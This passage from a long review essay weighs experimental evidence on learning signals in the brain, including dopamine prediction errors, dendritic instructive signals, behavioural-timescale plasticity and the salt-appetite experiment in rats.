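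Burke and colleagues report that a model in which rewards trigger backward-looking learning explains this scaling. The standard models don't predict the scaling because they leave the learning rate as a free parameter. But a reward prediction error model could fit the same data if its learning rate were set proportional to the time between rewards. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about what controls the speed of learning, but weaker evidence about what dopamine represents once the animal has learned.

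Qian and colleagues designed a more direct test. After mice had learned that a cue predicted reward, the researchers gave them extra rewards, either unannounced or after a second cue. The unannounced rewards weakened the response to the original cue more than the announced ones did. A forward-looking account predicts this difference, because unannounced rewards raise the mouse's general expectation of reward, so the original cue adds less to it. A backward-looking account predicts that both kinds of extra reward weaken the response equally, because the original cue preceded neither.

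In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* proposes that the mice partly treated the two cues as one. "The cue" would then still have come before every announced reward, which would protect the association. This is plausible, since animals generalize between cues with the same outcome, but it adds an assumption. Repeating the experiment with cues that the mice have been shown to tell apart would test that assumption.

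Prediction-error theories have become more flexible too. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* describes mice choosing between two options, where the better option switched without notice. Dopamine release best matched the reward prediction errors of a model that based its expectations on the mouse's probable beliefs about which option was currently better. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* instead judges how informative a cue is by comparing the rate of reward during the cue with the overall rate in the same setting. A tone during which food comes four times a minute is informative if food otherwise comes once an hour, but not if food comes four times a minute all day.

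The original recordings are therefore less specific evidence for prediction errors than they once seemed. Reward prediction error still explains a great deal, but researchers can fit it to many results by changing their assumptions about what the animal believes. They can also fit the backward-looking account to many results by changing their assumptions about which cues the animal confuses.

### Prediction errors without reward

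Dopamine may also carry signals other than the reward prediction error. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. They measured dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. In the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, but hardly responded to reward.

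They interpret this as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse goes left after a low sound half the time, each left turn has an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left 90% of the time, the error falls to 0.1. The dopamine response to the turn should therefore shrink with training, while the reward-related response to the sound should grow. An unfamiliar sound should reverse both changes.

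| Change | Tail: dopamine at the turn | Ventral striatum: dopamine at the sound |
|---|---|---|
| First to last training session | Fell (9 mice, d = 1.19) | Rose (7 mice, d = 1.25) |
| White noise replaces a familiar sound | Rose (6 mice, d = 1.81) | Fell (7 mice, d = 1.04) |

Here d is the difference in standard deviations. All four effects are large, but their sizes are imprecise because the samples are small. General alertness cannot easily explain why the effects go in opposite directions. The decline in the tail also remained after Greenstreet and colleagues accounted for changes in the speed and angle of the turns. When a reward was unexpectedly large or small, dopamine changed in the ventral striatum but not detectably in the tail.

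An action prediction error makes an animal repeat what it has done before, whether or not that was a good choice. In simulations, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it started by choosing at random and kept doing so. A learner with both action and reward prediction errors improved faster than one with reward prediction errors alone. It used the reward signal to find the right action, and the action signal then turned that action into a habit.

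Other laboratories have reported that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to air puffs and loud sounds, and have proposed that it signals errors in predicting threats. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice that showed action prediction errors, and suggest that two genetically distinct groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. Their fluorescent sensor couldn't show whether the groups are separate, because it detected dopamine in the tail regardless of which neurons released it. Action prediction errors may also be only a small part of the tail's signal, since a model of the task events explained a median of only 5.5% of its variation over a whole session, compared with 31.3% in the ventral striatum.

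Dopamine in the main parts of the striatum isn't purely about reward either. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn that one neutral cue followed another before pairing the second cue with reward. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward. This brings dopamine closer to a sensory prediction error, but a rise in dopamine could indicate how unexpected a sound was without indicating which sound should have come instead.

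These results fit Marblestone and colleagues' view that the brain has several objectives. They are less direct evidence for Byrnes's supervisory signals, because an action prediction error compares what the animal did with what it usually does, so no inborn circuit has to judge whether the action was good.

### How much dopamine reaches the cortex

Most of these dopamine measurements come from the striatum, and the songbird neurons also project to Area X, a part of the striatum. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* describes the striatum as a major target of dopamine neurons. Dopamine changes the synapses that carry input from the cortex to the striatum. This can teach an animal which of its thoughts or perceptions should lead to action, without changing how the cortex produces them.

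The cortex receives far fewer dopamine axons than the striatum. In rats and mice, most of them end in frontal areas. In monkeys and humans they are more widespread, but they are still sparse in the primary visual cortex. Dopamine stays longer in the prefrontal cortex than in the striatum because the proteins that remove it are scarcer there. A burst that lasts a fraction of a second in the striatum would be spread over a longer time in the prefrontal cortex.

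Sparse dopamine axons could still matter, since a little dopamine might be enough to switch plasticity on. But a dopamine prediction error in the striatum is not evidence that the cortex learns from that error. The sparse axons fit Byrnes's proposal that only part of the cortex receives the main reward signal, and they leave the visual cortex in particular needing another teaching signal.

### Mismatch responses in the visual cortex

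A sensory prediction error is the obvious candidate for that teaching signal. In 2012, Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener put mice on a treadmill in a virtual corridor whose walls moved past at the speed the mice ran. Occasionally the walls stopped briefly while the mouse kept running. Many neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the primary visual cortex responded strongly to the mismatch, as error neurons in predictive coding should. Since the image had stopped changing, the responses can't simply have come from unadapted neurons reacting to new input.

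Muzzu and Saleem proposed a simpler explanation in 2021. They showed mice drifting stripes that stopped unexpectedly, regardless of what the mouse was doing. Neurons in the visual cortex responded to these stops too, and more strongly when the mouse was running. These neurons tended to respond best to slow movement, so they may just have been detecting a slow image, while running amplified their response. This casts doubt on the idea that the neurons subtract a prediction based on the mouse's own movement. It doesn't rule out a prediction based on what the mouse has just seen, because the stops were still unexpected.

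Experiments with rare images have a different problem, the adaptation discussed earlier. The neurons that respond to a rare image have not adapted, so they respond strongly even if the cortex predicts nothing. Westerberg and colleagues (a 2024 preprint) separated the two explanations in mice and monkeys by making the change predictable. The animals repeatedly saw the sequence A, A, A, B, and then occasionally A, A, A, A. Adaptation should still produce a large response to the familiar B, whereas prediction should produce one to the unexpected fourth A. In the early visual areas, B evoked the large response, and the unexpected A had an effect only in higher areas.

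That is good evidence that many responses to rare stimuli in early visual cortex reflect adaptation. Predictive coding could still be right if early areas predict only the next moment from the last one, and higher areas predict the pattern of the whole sequence. But if early areas predict this badly, the theory has to explain what they learn from their errors. The responses to halted walls are harder to attribute to adaptation, though they might reflect a preference for slow movement. Even if some are real prediction errors, they don't by themselves favor predictive coding over O'Reilly's temporal-derivative theory, because both allow activity to change after a surprise.

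### Different signals for neighbouring neurons

Mismatch experiments also can't show whether each neuron gets a correction suited to its own role. Testing that requires knowing which neurons should become more active for the animal to improve, and nobody knows this for an ordinary task. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore chose those neurons themselves in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. The figures below come from their January 2025 preprint. According to MIT, where they did the work, *Nature* published the study in its 25 February 2026 issue.

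The experimenters recorded from the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, in six mice. In each mouse they picked eight or ten pyramidal neurons in layer 5 and divided them at random into two equal groups, P+ and P−. The mouse faced a striped pattern on a screen. When the P+ neurons were more active, the stripes rotated towards the horizontal, and when the P− neurons were, they rotated back towards the vertical. If the stripes became horizontal within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water. The error was therefore how far the stripes were from horizontal, and the experimenters knew exactly how each neuron affected it.

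At the start of training, the researchers set the threshold so that the mice would succeed about half the time by chance. Average success was 63% during the first eight days and 80% over the next six. The mice succeeded mostly by quietening the P− neurons, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

Francioni and colleagues used a microscope to measure calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, at two points on each apical dendrite, one near the cell body and the other just below the upper branches that receive feedback. Activity at the two points usually rose together, so the researchers fitted a line predicting the size of each upper event from the size of the lower one. If the line predicted 5 units and the upper dendrite showed 6, the remainder was +1, which indicates extra input to the upper dendrite. These remainders shifted in opposite directions in the two groups, whereas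 a broadcast signal should have shifted them in the same direction.

| Average remainder, in standard deviations | While the error was falling | While the error was rising |
|---|---|---|
| P+ neurons | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| P− neurons | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The difference between the groups was about 0.15 standard deviations in each case, which is small for any single event. But all six mice showed the pattern, even though the two groups were intermingled and neurons had been assigned to them at random. The signals also contained some information about success. A classifier using the remainders of all the recorded neurons from the two seconds before a trial ended could tell successful trials from failures 57% of the time, compared with 49% for shuffled data. Using the two seconds after the outcome, it was correct 63% of the time, compared with 52% for shuffled data.

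To test whether learning depends on these signals, the team used light to activate inhibitory neurons in layer 1 that act on the apical dendrites. The difference between P+ and P− neurons disappeared, and so did the improvement. The success rate was 51% early in training and 56% later, neither reliably above chance. But the light also reduced overall activity in layer 5 neurons by about four-fifths. Francioni and colleagues recalibrated the task to this lower level so the mice could still succeed, but a mostly silent cortex might fail to learn for reasons other than a missing error signal. A better test would reverse the dendritic signal in a few neurons without changing their overall activity.

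In this task, the error also falls whenever P+ neurons become more active, so extra input to their dendrites at that moment could simply be driving them. But the remainders were calculated to be independent of the size of the lower event, and the pattern held in neurons whose activity near the cell body was the same whether the error was rising or falling. The direction of the dendritic signal also predicted how a neuron's activity would change over training, as a teaching signal should. Francioni and colleagues still say they can't tell how much the signal helps to control activity from moment to moment and how much it changes synapses.

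The dendrites also followed changes in the error rather than its size. In backpropagation, the error stays large for as long as a mouse's stripes are stuck 60 degrees from the target, but these dendrites would have signalled little until the stripes moved. Francioni and colleagues suggest that the result may better fit target propagation, in which feedback gives each neuron a target level of activity instead of an error. This is similar to prospective configuration, in which activity also moves towards a better pattern before the synapses change. The source of the signal is unknown but could be a higher area, a neuromodulator or the local circuit.

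The study is the best evidence so far that neighbouring cortical neurons receive different signals depending on how each neuron affects the outcome. It is evidence against a purely broadcast signal, at least in this task. It doesn't show that signals pass correctly through many areas, which is the hard part of credit assignment. The mice had to adjust only a few neurons and got direct visual feedback on how they were doing.

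### Planning and habit in the same neurons

Researchers studying the frontal cortex ask mainly what an animal learns from a reward, rather than how a neuron is corrected. A model-free learner repeats whatever came before a reward, while a model-based learner also uses its knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose option A usually leads to a blue room and option B to a red one, but this time A leads to the red room, where the animal finds a large reward. A model-free animal will choose A again, while a model-based one will choose B because it is more likely to lead back to the red room.

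In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues gave two macaques a task of this kind. Each first choice led to its usual second stage 70% of the time and to the other one 30% of the time, and the rewards available there changed every few trials. The monkeys behaved mostly like model-based learners, with some model-free influence. The team recorded 661 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the outer side of the frontal lobe), and two parts of the striatum, the caudate and the putamen.

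They then checked whether each neuron's firing followed the value that a model-based or a model-free learner would give the two options. In the anterior cingulate cortex, 30% of neurons followed only the model-based value, compared with 10% expected by chance, and 18% followed both, compared with 1% by chance. In the caudate, 23% followed only the model-based value and 8% followed both. Caudate neurons also reversed their response to the options within about 0.2 seconds of an unusual transition, as if the monkey had realized its choice would not bring what it had hoped for.

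The clearest sign of a prediction error came from the striatum. When the monkey learned the size of its reward, neurons in the caudate and putamen fired more if the reward was large, and less if the previous one had been large. A prediction error should show this pattern, because a large earlier reward raises the expectation. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex fired less on average for larger rewards, and their firing still reflected the last reward through most of the next trial. That persistence would fit Wang and colleagues' proposal that the prefrontal cortex can learn through its ongoing activity, without changing synapses each time. But a neuron that represents the value of an option reflects what the animal has learned, and its activity need not be the signal that drove the learning.

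Signals related to prediction errors were weak in this experiment, but other studies, including *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, have found them in the frontal cortex. The sample is also uneven, with 508 of the 661 neurons coming from one monkey. Miranda and colleagues point out that a model-free learner can look model-based if it learns to recognize hidden features of the task. They also acknowledge that the monkeys had a lot of training before the recordings began. The signals that were most active while the monkeys first worked out the task may have faded by then.

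Many neurons also carried several signals at once. In the average cingulate neuron, whether the transition was usual or unusual explained more than 0.3% of the variation in firing from the transition until the monkey learned its reward. The effect was weaker in the other regions. Cingulate neurons that were more sensitive to transitions and rewards also carried more information about the monkey's choice. When one neuron carries information about reward, transition, choice and value, its firing alone doesn't reveal which of these a downstream synapse uses. A synapse that receives input from thousands of differently tuned neighbours on the same dendrite might respond to a combination of signals that the experimenters never computed.

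### Signals that are too fast to see

Some theories of the cortex propose errors that last only about a tenth of a second, which is too short for most of these methods to resolve. Francioni and colleagues took about 15 images a second at each depth, so a 100-millisecond error would fall within one or two images. They counted events up to half a second apart as simultaneous and averaged the task error over two seconds. In O'Reilly's theory, the error is the difference between a prediction phase and an outcome phase. Calcium imaging would merge the two phases into a single event and lose that difference.

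Electrodes can time single spikes, so they could test whether a brief rise in firing strengthens a synapse and a brief fall weakens it. But an electrode outside the cell can't show whether the input that caused a spike reached the apical or the basal dendrites. Fluorescent voltage indicators can in principle record a dendrite's voltage fast enough, but they are still hard to use on many dendrites deep in the cortex of a moving animal. If researchers could use them this way in the brain-computer interface task, they could see whether an apical voltage appears after an unexpected movement of the stripes, as the dendritic theories predict, or whether the whole neuron shifts from one level of activity to another.

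## Experiments that change the signal and measure the learning

Experimenters can find out whether learning depends on a signal by changing the signal. Recording alone can't show this. If a burst of firing causes learning, adding it when nothing surprising has happened should produce learning, and removing it after a surprise should prevent learning. If the burst merely accompanies learning, neither change should have these effects.

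Varying the timing of a dopamine burst helps distinguish learning from a general increase in activity. Extra dopamine can make a rat more active, so it may visit the food tray more often without having learned anything. But if dopamine acts as a teaching signal, the rat should learn about whatever happened around the time of the burst, and the same burst a minute later should not have this effect.

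Interventions can mislead too. Francioni and colleagues' mice stopped improving when the researchers suppressed the apical dendrites, but this also removed most of the neurons' ordinary activity. Experiments that add a signal may use artificial bursts that are stronger or more synchronized than any natural one. Such experiments can show that the brain is able to learn from these bursts, but not how often it learns this way in ordinary life.

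### Rising and falling activity at a synapse

O'Reilly's temporal-derivative theory makes the unusual prediction that single synapses respond to changes in activity but not to its level. Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested this in slices of hippocampus from mice 16 to 18 days old and reported the results in a 2026 preprint, *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*. The team stimulated incoming axons at 25 or 50 pulses per second while injecting a correspondingly small or large current into the receiving neuron. Each pattern lasted 200 milliseconds and could change halfway through. After ten repetitions, the team waited half an hour and measured how strongly the neuron responded to a standard pulse.

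The theory's rule, in the version they tested, is

Δw ∝ x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻,

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y that of the receiving neuron, and the plus and minus signs mark the second and first halves. A simple Hebbian rule would instead follow the average of the product xy over the whole window. If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, the two rules give quite different predictions:

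| Stimulation | Temporal-derivative rule | Simple Hebbian rule | Measured strength (1 = no change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | +3 | 2.5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 (12 cells) |
| 50 Hz, then 25 Hz | −3 | 2.5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 (18 cells) |
| 25 Hz throughout | 0 | 1 | 1.12 ± 0.15 (12 cells) |
| 50 Hz throughout | 0 | 4 | 1.09 ± 0.08 (11 cells) |

The result of the steady 50 Hz condition is hard to explain with a Hebbian account. This condition had the most joint activity, so it should have strengthened the synapses most, yet they hardly changed. The rising and falling patterns are also hard to explain, because they had opposite effects despite containing the same total activity. Many Hebbian models add a threshold, with low calcium weakening a synapse and high calcium strengthening it, but this explains neither result unless the order of events also matters.

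The difference between rising and falling activity is better supported than the difference between rising activity and steady 50 Hz. A rough calculation from the means and standard errors puts the first at nearly four standard errors and the second at just under two. The data are also consistent with a modest strengthening at steady 50 Hz, which a larger sample might detect.

A defender of Hebbian learning could question whether the condition with the most stimulation had the most activity. Jang and colleagues report that the receiving neurons often fired less than intended, and sometimes settled into a sustained voltage without the expected spikes. They kept the injected currents fixed because they reasoned that synapses respond mainly to that voltage. Measuring calcium at the synapses would show whether the joint signal was highest at steady 50 Hz.

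The design also left out the case that matters most to the theory, where only the receiving unit's activity changes. In the chain of three units described earlier, a change in the hidden unit's activity has to drive learning while the input unit's activity stays the same. Jang and colleagues always changed activity on both sides of the connection together, and they list the coordination between the two sides as an open question.

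The experiment showed that some synapses can respond to the direction of a change in activity over 200 milliseconds, which the theory needs and simple Hebbian rules don't explain. But no result from this slice could show that the cortex learns this way. The cells came from the hippocampus, and the slice had no thalamus to impose an outcome on a prediction. The experimenters chose both levels of activity, so nothing was being predicted. If cortical synapses responded the same way, that would be a problem for standard predictive coding, in which error neurons should keep driving learning for as long as they fire. The experiment provides little evidence about theories that put errors in apical dendrites, because it didn't vary the input to those dendrites separately.

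### Plasticity that reaches back several seconds

A window of 200 milliseconds is too short for much of what animals learn. A mouse that finds water may need to credit a turn it made three seconds earlier, and by then the neurons that represented the turn represent something else. Theorists have long proposed that each synapse keeps an eligibility trace, a temporary chemical record of its recent activity. The synapse changes only if an instructive signal arrives before the trace fades.

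In the simplest version,

Δw ∝ (trace left at the synapse) × (instructive signal).

Suppose the trace halves every second. A synapse that was active two seconds before the signal keeps a quarter of its trace, and one active half a second before keeps about 70%. A synapse that was silent has no trace and doesn't change, so a single signal to the whole neuron can affect each of its synapses differently.

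Jeffrey Magee's laboratory discovered behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity, or BTSP, in area CA1 of the hippocampus, where many neurons are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place. The researchers recorded from mice running on a treadmill. Now and then a silent neuron had a plateau potential, a long voltage change in its dendrites, and on the following laps it fired near where the mouse had been during the plateau. The team could also induce this change. According to Madar, Milstein and colleagues, in *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, experimenters typically inject a strong current into a neuron for about 300 milliseconds at the same place on five laps, and the neuron becomes a place cell for that location. Trains of rapid spikes without a plateau don't have this effect.

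Running speed can be used to test the long window. If a plateau strengthens inputs that were active up to two seconds earlier, it will strengthen inputs from places up to 20 centimetres back when a mouse runs at 10 centimetres per second, and up to 60 centimetres back at 30 centimetres per second. As this predicts, faster running produces wider place fields. In slices, one group of inputs became stronger even when the bursts that triggered the change came four seconds after the inputs were active.

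The traces are at least partly specific to individual synapses. In *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity* (Jain, Nakahata and colleagues, 2024), the experimenters induced BTSP at a single dendritic spine, the tiny protrusion that receives one synapse, by releasing a neurotransmitter onto it and stimulating the neuron seconds before or after. Madar and colleagues describe a second trace, which the plateau leaves throughout the neuron. This trace lets synapses that receive input shortly afterwards change too. How a synapse changes also depends on its existing strength. A plateau far from a neuron's current place field can weaken the synapses that produce the old field while strengthening those for a new one.

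Unlike Hebbian learning, BTSP doesn't require the sending and receiving neurons to be active together, and a single event can produce a change that would otherwise take many pairings. But a longer window between the two neurons' activity doesn't by itself exclude rules based on spike timing. *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window* (Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that such rules can reach behavioural timescales when neurons fire irregularly, as they do in a living brain, whereas the standard experiments used regular, isolated pairs of spikes.

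BTSP is relevant to the cortex's learning signal because something has to trigger the plateau. In CA1, much of the trigger comes from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area that sends input to the far end of the dendrites. The medial and lateral parts of that area seem to have different functions. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* describes mice learning an odour memory task. When the researchers induced plateau-like events in single neurons, those neurons then responded to new odours. Inhibiting the medial entorhinal cortex made natural plateau-like events rarer, while inhibiting the lateral part made them less effective at creating odour responses.

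A plateau is a much simpler learning signal than the errors in backpropagation. It makes the neuron respond to whatever inputs were active around that time, but doesn't specify how far the neuron's output was too high or too low. Unlike a signal broadcast to all neurons, a plateau can occur in one neuron and not its neighbour. The brain would still need a way to choose which neurons should have plateaus, which is itself a credit assignment problem.

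### Plateaus in the cortex

CA1 may also be unusual. In CA3, the neighbouring part of the hippocampus, *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* reports that 60 of 63 plateaus produced no substantial change in activity at the place where they occurred, while the other three created new place fields. So in some kinds of pyramidal neuron, a plateau isn't enough to change activity substantially.

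Two preprints from 2025 report BTSP-like learning in layer 5 of mouse visual cortex. *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* reports that plateaus were common in the primary visual cortex and that a single one could lastingly change a neuron's response to visual stimuli. Experimentally induced plateaus worked as well as natural ones. In slices, a few pairings of input and plateau, seconds apart, were enough to change the synapses that had received the input.

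The other preprint, *Rapid neocortical network modifications via dendritic plateau potential induced plasticity*, connects the process more closely to learning. When the researchers introduced a new rewarded stimulus while recording from a higher visual area, some neurons abruptly changed which stimulus they preferred. Induced plateaus altered neurons' responses, sometimes from one trial to the next, but trains of rapid spikes had no effect. The population adapted more slowly when the researchers inhibited the outer dendrites where plateaus begin. This agrees with Francioni and colleagues' result and has a similar weakness.

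*Discovery and characterization of plateau potentials in cortical neurons of awake mice*, Mojica Soto-Albors's doctoral thesis at MIT, reports a conflicting result, also from the primary visual cortex. Inducing plateaus did not change the neurons' spiking, but somewhat weakened their voltage responses below the spike threshold. Differences in cortical layer, in how the experimenters triggered the plateaus, or in what the mice were watching could explain the disagreement. Until someone finds out which of these matters, it is too early to treat BTSP as a general rule of cortical learning.

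The source of the instructive signal in layer 5 is unknown. O'Reilly, who cites a 2026 review by Magee on this point, suggests that the signal comes from the ventral anterior nucleus, a part of the thalamus. This nucleus receives input from the motor cortex, is controlled by the basal ganglia, and sends widely branching axons to the surface of the cortex, where the apical dendrites end. Signals about an action could therefore tune neurons even in the visual cortex. The anatomy makes this possible, but testing it would require silencing those axons and seeing whether plateaus, and the learning that follows them, become rarer.

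These results fit best with theories in which input to the apical dendrites guides learning in the rest of the neuron, and less well with a theory that relies only on changes within 200 milliseconds. O'Reilly regards the fast process as a supplement that tunes output neurons. He compares it to reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a complicated network alone and train only the connections that read it out. He also cites evidence that the fast changes in CA1 are mostly transient. His view would be harder to maintain if the changes in visual cortex turned out to last for weeks.

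### Artificial dopamine bursts and blocked learning

A widely released chemical could also be the signal that turns eligibility traces into lasting changes. Dopamine neurons fire when reward exceeds expectation, and in 2013 Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues used an effect called blocking to test whether that firing causes learning. If a rat has learned that a sound predicts sugar water, and the experimenter then adds a light to the sound, the rat learns little about the light. The sugar water arrives as expected, so the prediction error is close to zero and drives little learning.

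Steinberg and colleagues added the missing error. They gave two groups of rats a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons, so that a laser could trigger bursts through an optical fibre. One group received bursts as the sugar water arrived during the trials with both cues. The other received the same stimulation between trials, and a third group lacked the protein. When the team later presented the visual cue alone, the rats with well-timed bursts spent more time at the sugar-water port than either control group, so the stimulation hadn't just made them more active.

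In the earlier formula, suppose the sugar water is worth 1 and the sound already predicts all of it, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If a dopamine burst acts like an extra error of 0.5 and each cue's value changes by half the error, the new cue gains 0.25 on the first trial. Steinberg and colleagues also withheld sugar water that the rats expected or replaced it with plain water. Rats normally stop responding to the cue after a while when this happens, but dopamine bursts at the usual time of reward kept them responding for longer.

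The experiment is strong evidence that dopamine can cause learning about reward, but it doesn't establish that the brain treats the burst as a prediction error. Rats will work to receive stimulation of these neurons, so the burst might have acted as an extra reward, and some other part of the brain would then have registered that the outcome was better than expected. The backward-looking account of dopamine could also explain the result, if a burst marks an event as important enough for the animal to search its memory for causes.

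Sharpe and colleagues (2017) tested whether dopamine bursts could support learning in a phase without reward. Rats first learned that one neutral cue predicted a second. A new cue was then presented together with the first. Because the first cue already predicted the second, learning about the new cue should have been blocked, but triggering dopamine bursts restored it. After the rats learned that the second cue predicted food, they also looked for food when they encountered the new cue, which had never been paired with food. This is hard to explain if dopamine only attaches value to whatever came before it. It fits Costa and colleagues' recordings, which found dopamine responses to errors in predicting neutral events.

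In both experiments, the cues present determined what the rat learned about, as eligibility traces would allow. The burst carried no information about which cue that should be. A single broadcast signal can therefore teach something specific when few cues are competing for the credit. This doesn't solve the noise problem of training a deep network with one number. The experiments also can't show which synapses changed. Since dopamine mainly reaches the striatum, the results support both Byrnes's idea that it trains forecasts of value there and simpler theories with one reward signal. They are also compatible with a cortex that learns mostly from other signals.

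### Noradrenaline and the speed of learning

Noradrenaline reaches far more of the cortex than dopamine does. Most of it comes from the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem. Jordan and Keller (2023) measured the activity of its axons in mice running through a virtual corridor. The axons became active when the walls' movement unexpectedly didn't match the mouse's running, and the response grew with the size of the mismatch. Axons in motor and visual areas responded similarly. They also responded to stimuli such as puffs of air.

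The signal was unsigned, meaning that it indicated how large an error was but not in which direction. It couldn't instruct a neuron to fire more or less. It could, however, tell the whole cortex that its predictions were poor and that it should learn faster, for example by raising the learning rate in

Δw = learning rate × error at the synapse.

If a local error gives a synaptic change of 0.2 before scaling, a learning rate of 0.01 reduces that change to 0.002. Raising the rate to 0.05 makes the change 0.01, with the same sign.

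To test this idea, Jordan and Keller stimulated the axons while mice ran and saw the visual movement that their running produced. With experience, the visual cortex normally comes to respond less to movement that the animal causes itself. A few minutes of stimulation reduced the response about as much as days of visual experience usually do during development, and the reduction was specific to the stimulus the mice had seen. Stimulation had only a small immediate effect on the neurons' responses to visual stimuli, so general excitation is an unlikely explanation.

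Earlier work on cortical slices suggests how this might happen. He and colleagues (2015) found that pairing activity on the two sides of a synapse left two silent traces, one for strengthening and one for weakening. Noradrenaline converted the first into lasting strengthening, and serotonin converted the second into lasting weakening. Local activity could therefore make particular synapses eligible for change, with a neuromodulator determining whether they change.

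Jordan and Keller's result favours the view that noradrenaline adjusts the rate of learning, and it is evidence against noradrenaline being the cortex's only teaching signal. Any of the theories about local errors could still be right, because predictive coding, dendritic errors and temporal derivatives would all produce faster learning if something raised the rate. The result also shows that the visual cortex receives a broadcast signal related to prediction failures, and that this signal doesn't depend on food or water.

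### What visual cortex learns without reward

Experimenters can also leave a signal out. Researchers often train mice to tell two images apart, see that neurons in the visual cortex begin to distinguish them better, and attribute the change to the rewards. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) added a comparison that such studies usually lack, with mice that saw the same things but received no reward. The rewarded mice ran through virtual corridors with natural textures on the walls, such as leaves, and received water in only one of two kinds of corridor. The team recorded from up to 90,000 neurons at once.

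In the trained mice, the visual cortex changed as behaviour improved. Most of the same changes also appeared in the mice that had only been exposed to the corridors, so they are not evidence that reward shaped the neurons. These shared changes were largest in higher visual areas towards the middle of the brain. In higher visual areas further forward, activity ramped up before an expected reward only in the trained mice, so this signal did depend on reward.

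Zhong and colleagues then found that mice that had already seen the textures without reward learned the rewarded task faster than mice that had not. As in the two-stage training of language models, the first stage makes later learning from reward easier because the system can already distinguish the relevant inputs.

Reward evidently isn't needed for much of the change in visual cortex. That favours theories in which the cortex finds its targets in the input, but it doesn't favour prediction theories over the others. A Hebbian rule that picks up features that often occur together could also learn to distinguish leaves from other textures. The neural changes depended more on what the patterns looked like than on where in the corridor they appeared, which is weak evidence that the mice's visual cortex wasn't memorizing the sequence of views to predict the next one. To test whether the cortex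 learns by prediction, an experiment could show mice the same images in either a predictable or a random order. If the cortex learns by predicting the next input, the order should strongly affect what it learns.

"Without reward" also means only that the experimenters gave no reward. A mouse may find a new corridor interesting, and any inborn reward for novelty would still have been present in the unrewarded group, as would noradrenaline and acetylcholine. The experiment is therefore compatible with Marblestone and colleagues' proposal that the brain generates several objectives internally. It does make it less likely that water rewards, or the dopamine they trigger, caused most of the change.

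### Rats that suddenly want salt

All of these experiments change what reaches the synapses during learning. Robinson and Berridge (2013) instead kept the training the same and changed what the animal needed afterwards. Byrnes describes the experiment in detail in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an essay he has since marked as outdated. The rats had never been short of salt. In the test cage, a lever appeared with a sound, then a device sprayed extremely salty water into their mouths. The rats were repelled and soon avoided the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

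The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a state of severe salt deprivation. The next time the lever appeared, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it. They had never tasted salt while they needed it, so no reward could have taught them to approach. Tests with a control lever and control rats make it unlikely that the drugs made the rats more willing to approach things in general.

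The result is a problem for the simplest reinforcement learning, in which the brain stores one value for each cue. Suppose the salty water had a value of −1, and training had brought V(lever) to −0.9. The drugs give the rat no new experience of the lever, so V(lever) should still be −0.9, and the rat should keep away until it discovers that salt now tastes good. A brain that had stored what the lever predicts could respond at once. It could hold a forecast of 0.9 for the taste of salt and multiply this by the current worth of salt:

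- before the injection, 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9;
- after the injection, 0.9 × (+1) = +0.9.

So the brain computes at least part of the cue's value when the cue appears, from a learned forecast and the body's current state. The experiment doesn't show where this happens, but Byrnes's theory places it in the steering subsystem. In his theory, when the lever appears, a Thought Assessor forecasts the taste of salt, and an inborn circuit gives that forecast a positive value if the body lacks salt. The rat doesn't need to have been deprived of salt before, because the rule connecting the need to the taste evolved.

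Another possibility is that the cortex simulates the salt water and the brain's reward circuits evaluate how good it would be in the body's current state. Byrnes finds this implausible because the real reward calculation involves thousands of pain receptors, hormones and several brain regions, and he doesn't see how the cortex could run all of that on an imagined event. But it might need only the part of the calculation that deals with taste. The two proposals would then differ little, since both combine learned knowledge about the cue with an inborn evaluation of salt.

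Byrnes originally placed the salt forecast in the amygdala, but later preferred a circuit connecting the insula, a part of the cortex involved in taste, with the ventral striatum. He also now thinks he was wrong to call the behaviour a plan. Touching the lever never delivered anything, so gnawing it made no sense as a way of getting salt. Animals often approach a cue for something they want even when this achieves nothing. The sudden change of value is just as striking on this reading, but the experiment is weaker evidence that rats reason about the consequences of their actions.

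The result is a problem for Pope and Turner's shard theory if we take the theory to mean that past rewards build every motive, since no past reward favoured this lever. They could reply that salt appetite is one of the inborn reactions from which learning starts. Salt is also easy for the genome to specify, because taste receptors detect it directly. We can't infer from the rats' behaviour whether the brain handles social motives in the same way.

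## Inferring the objective from brain activity and behaviour

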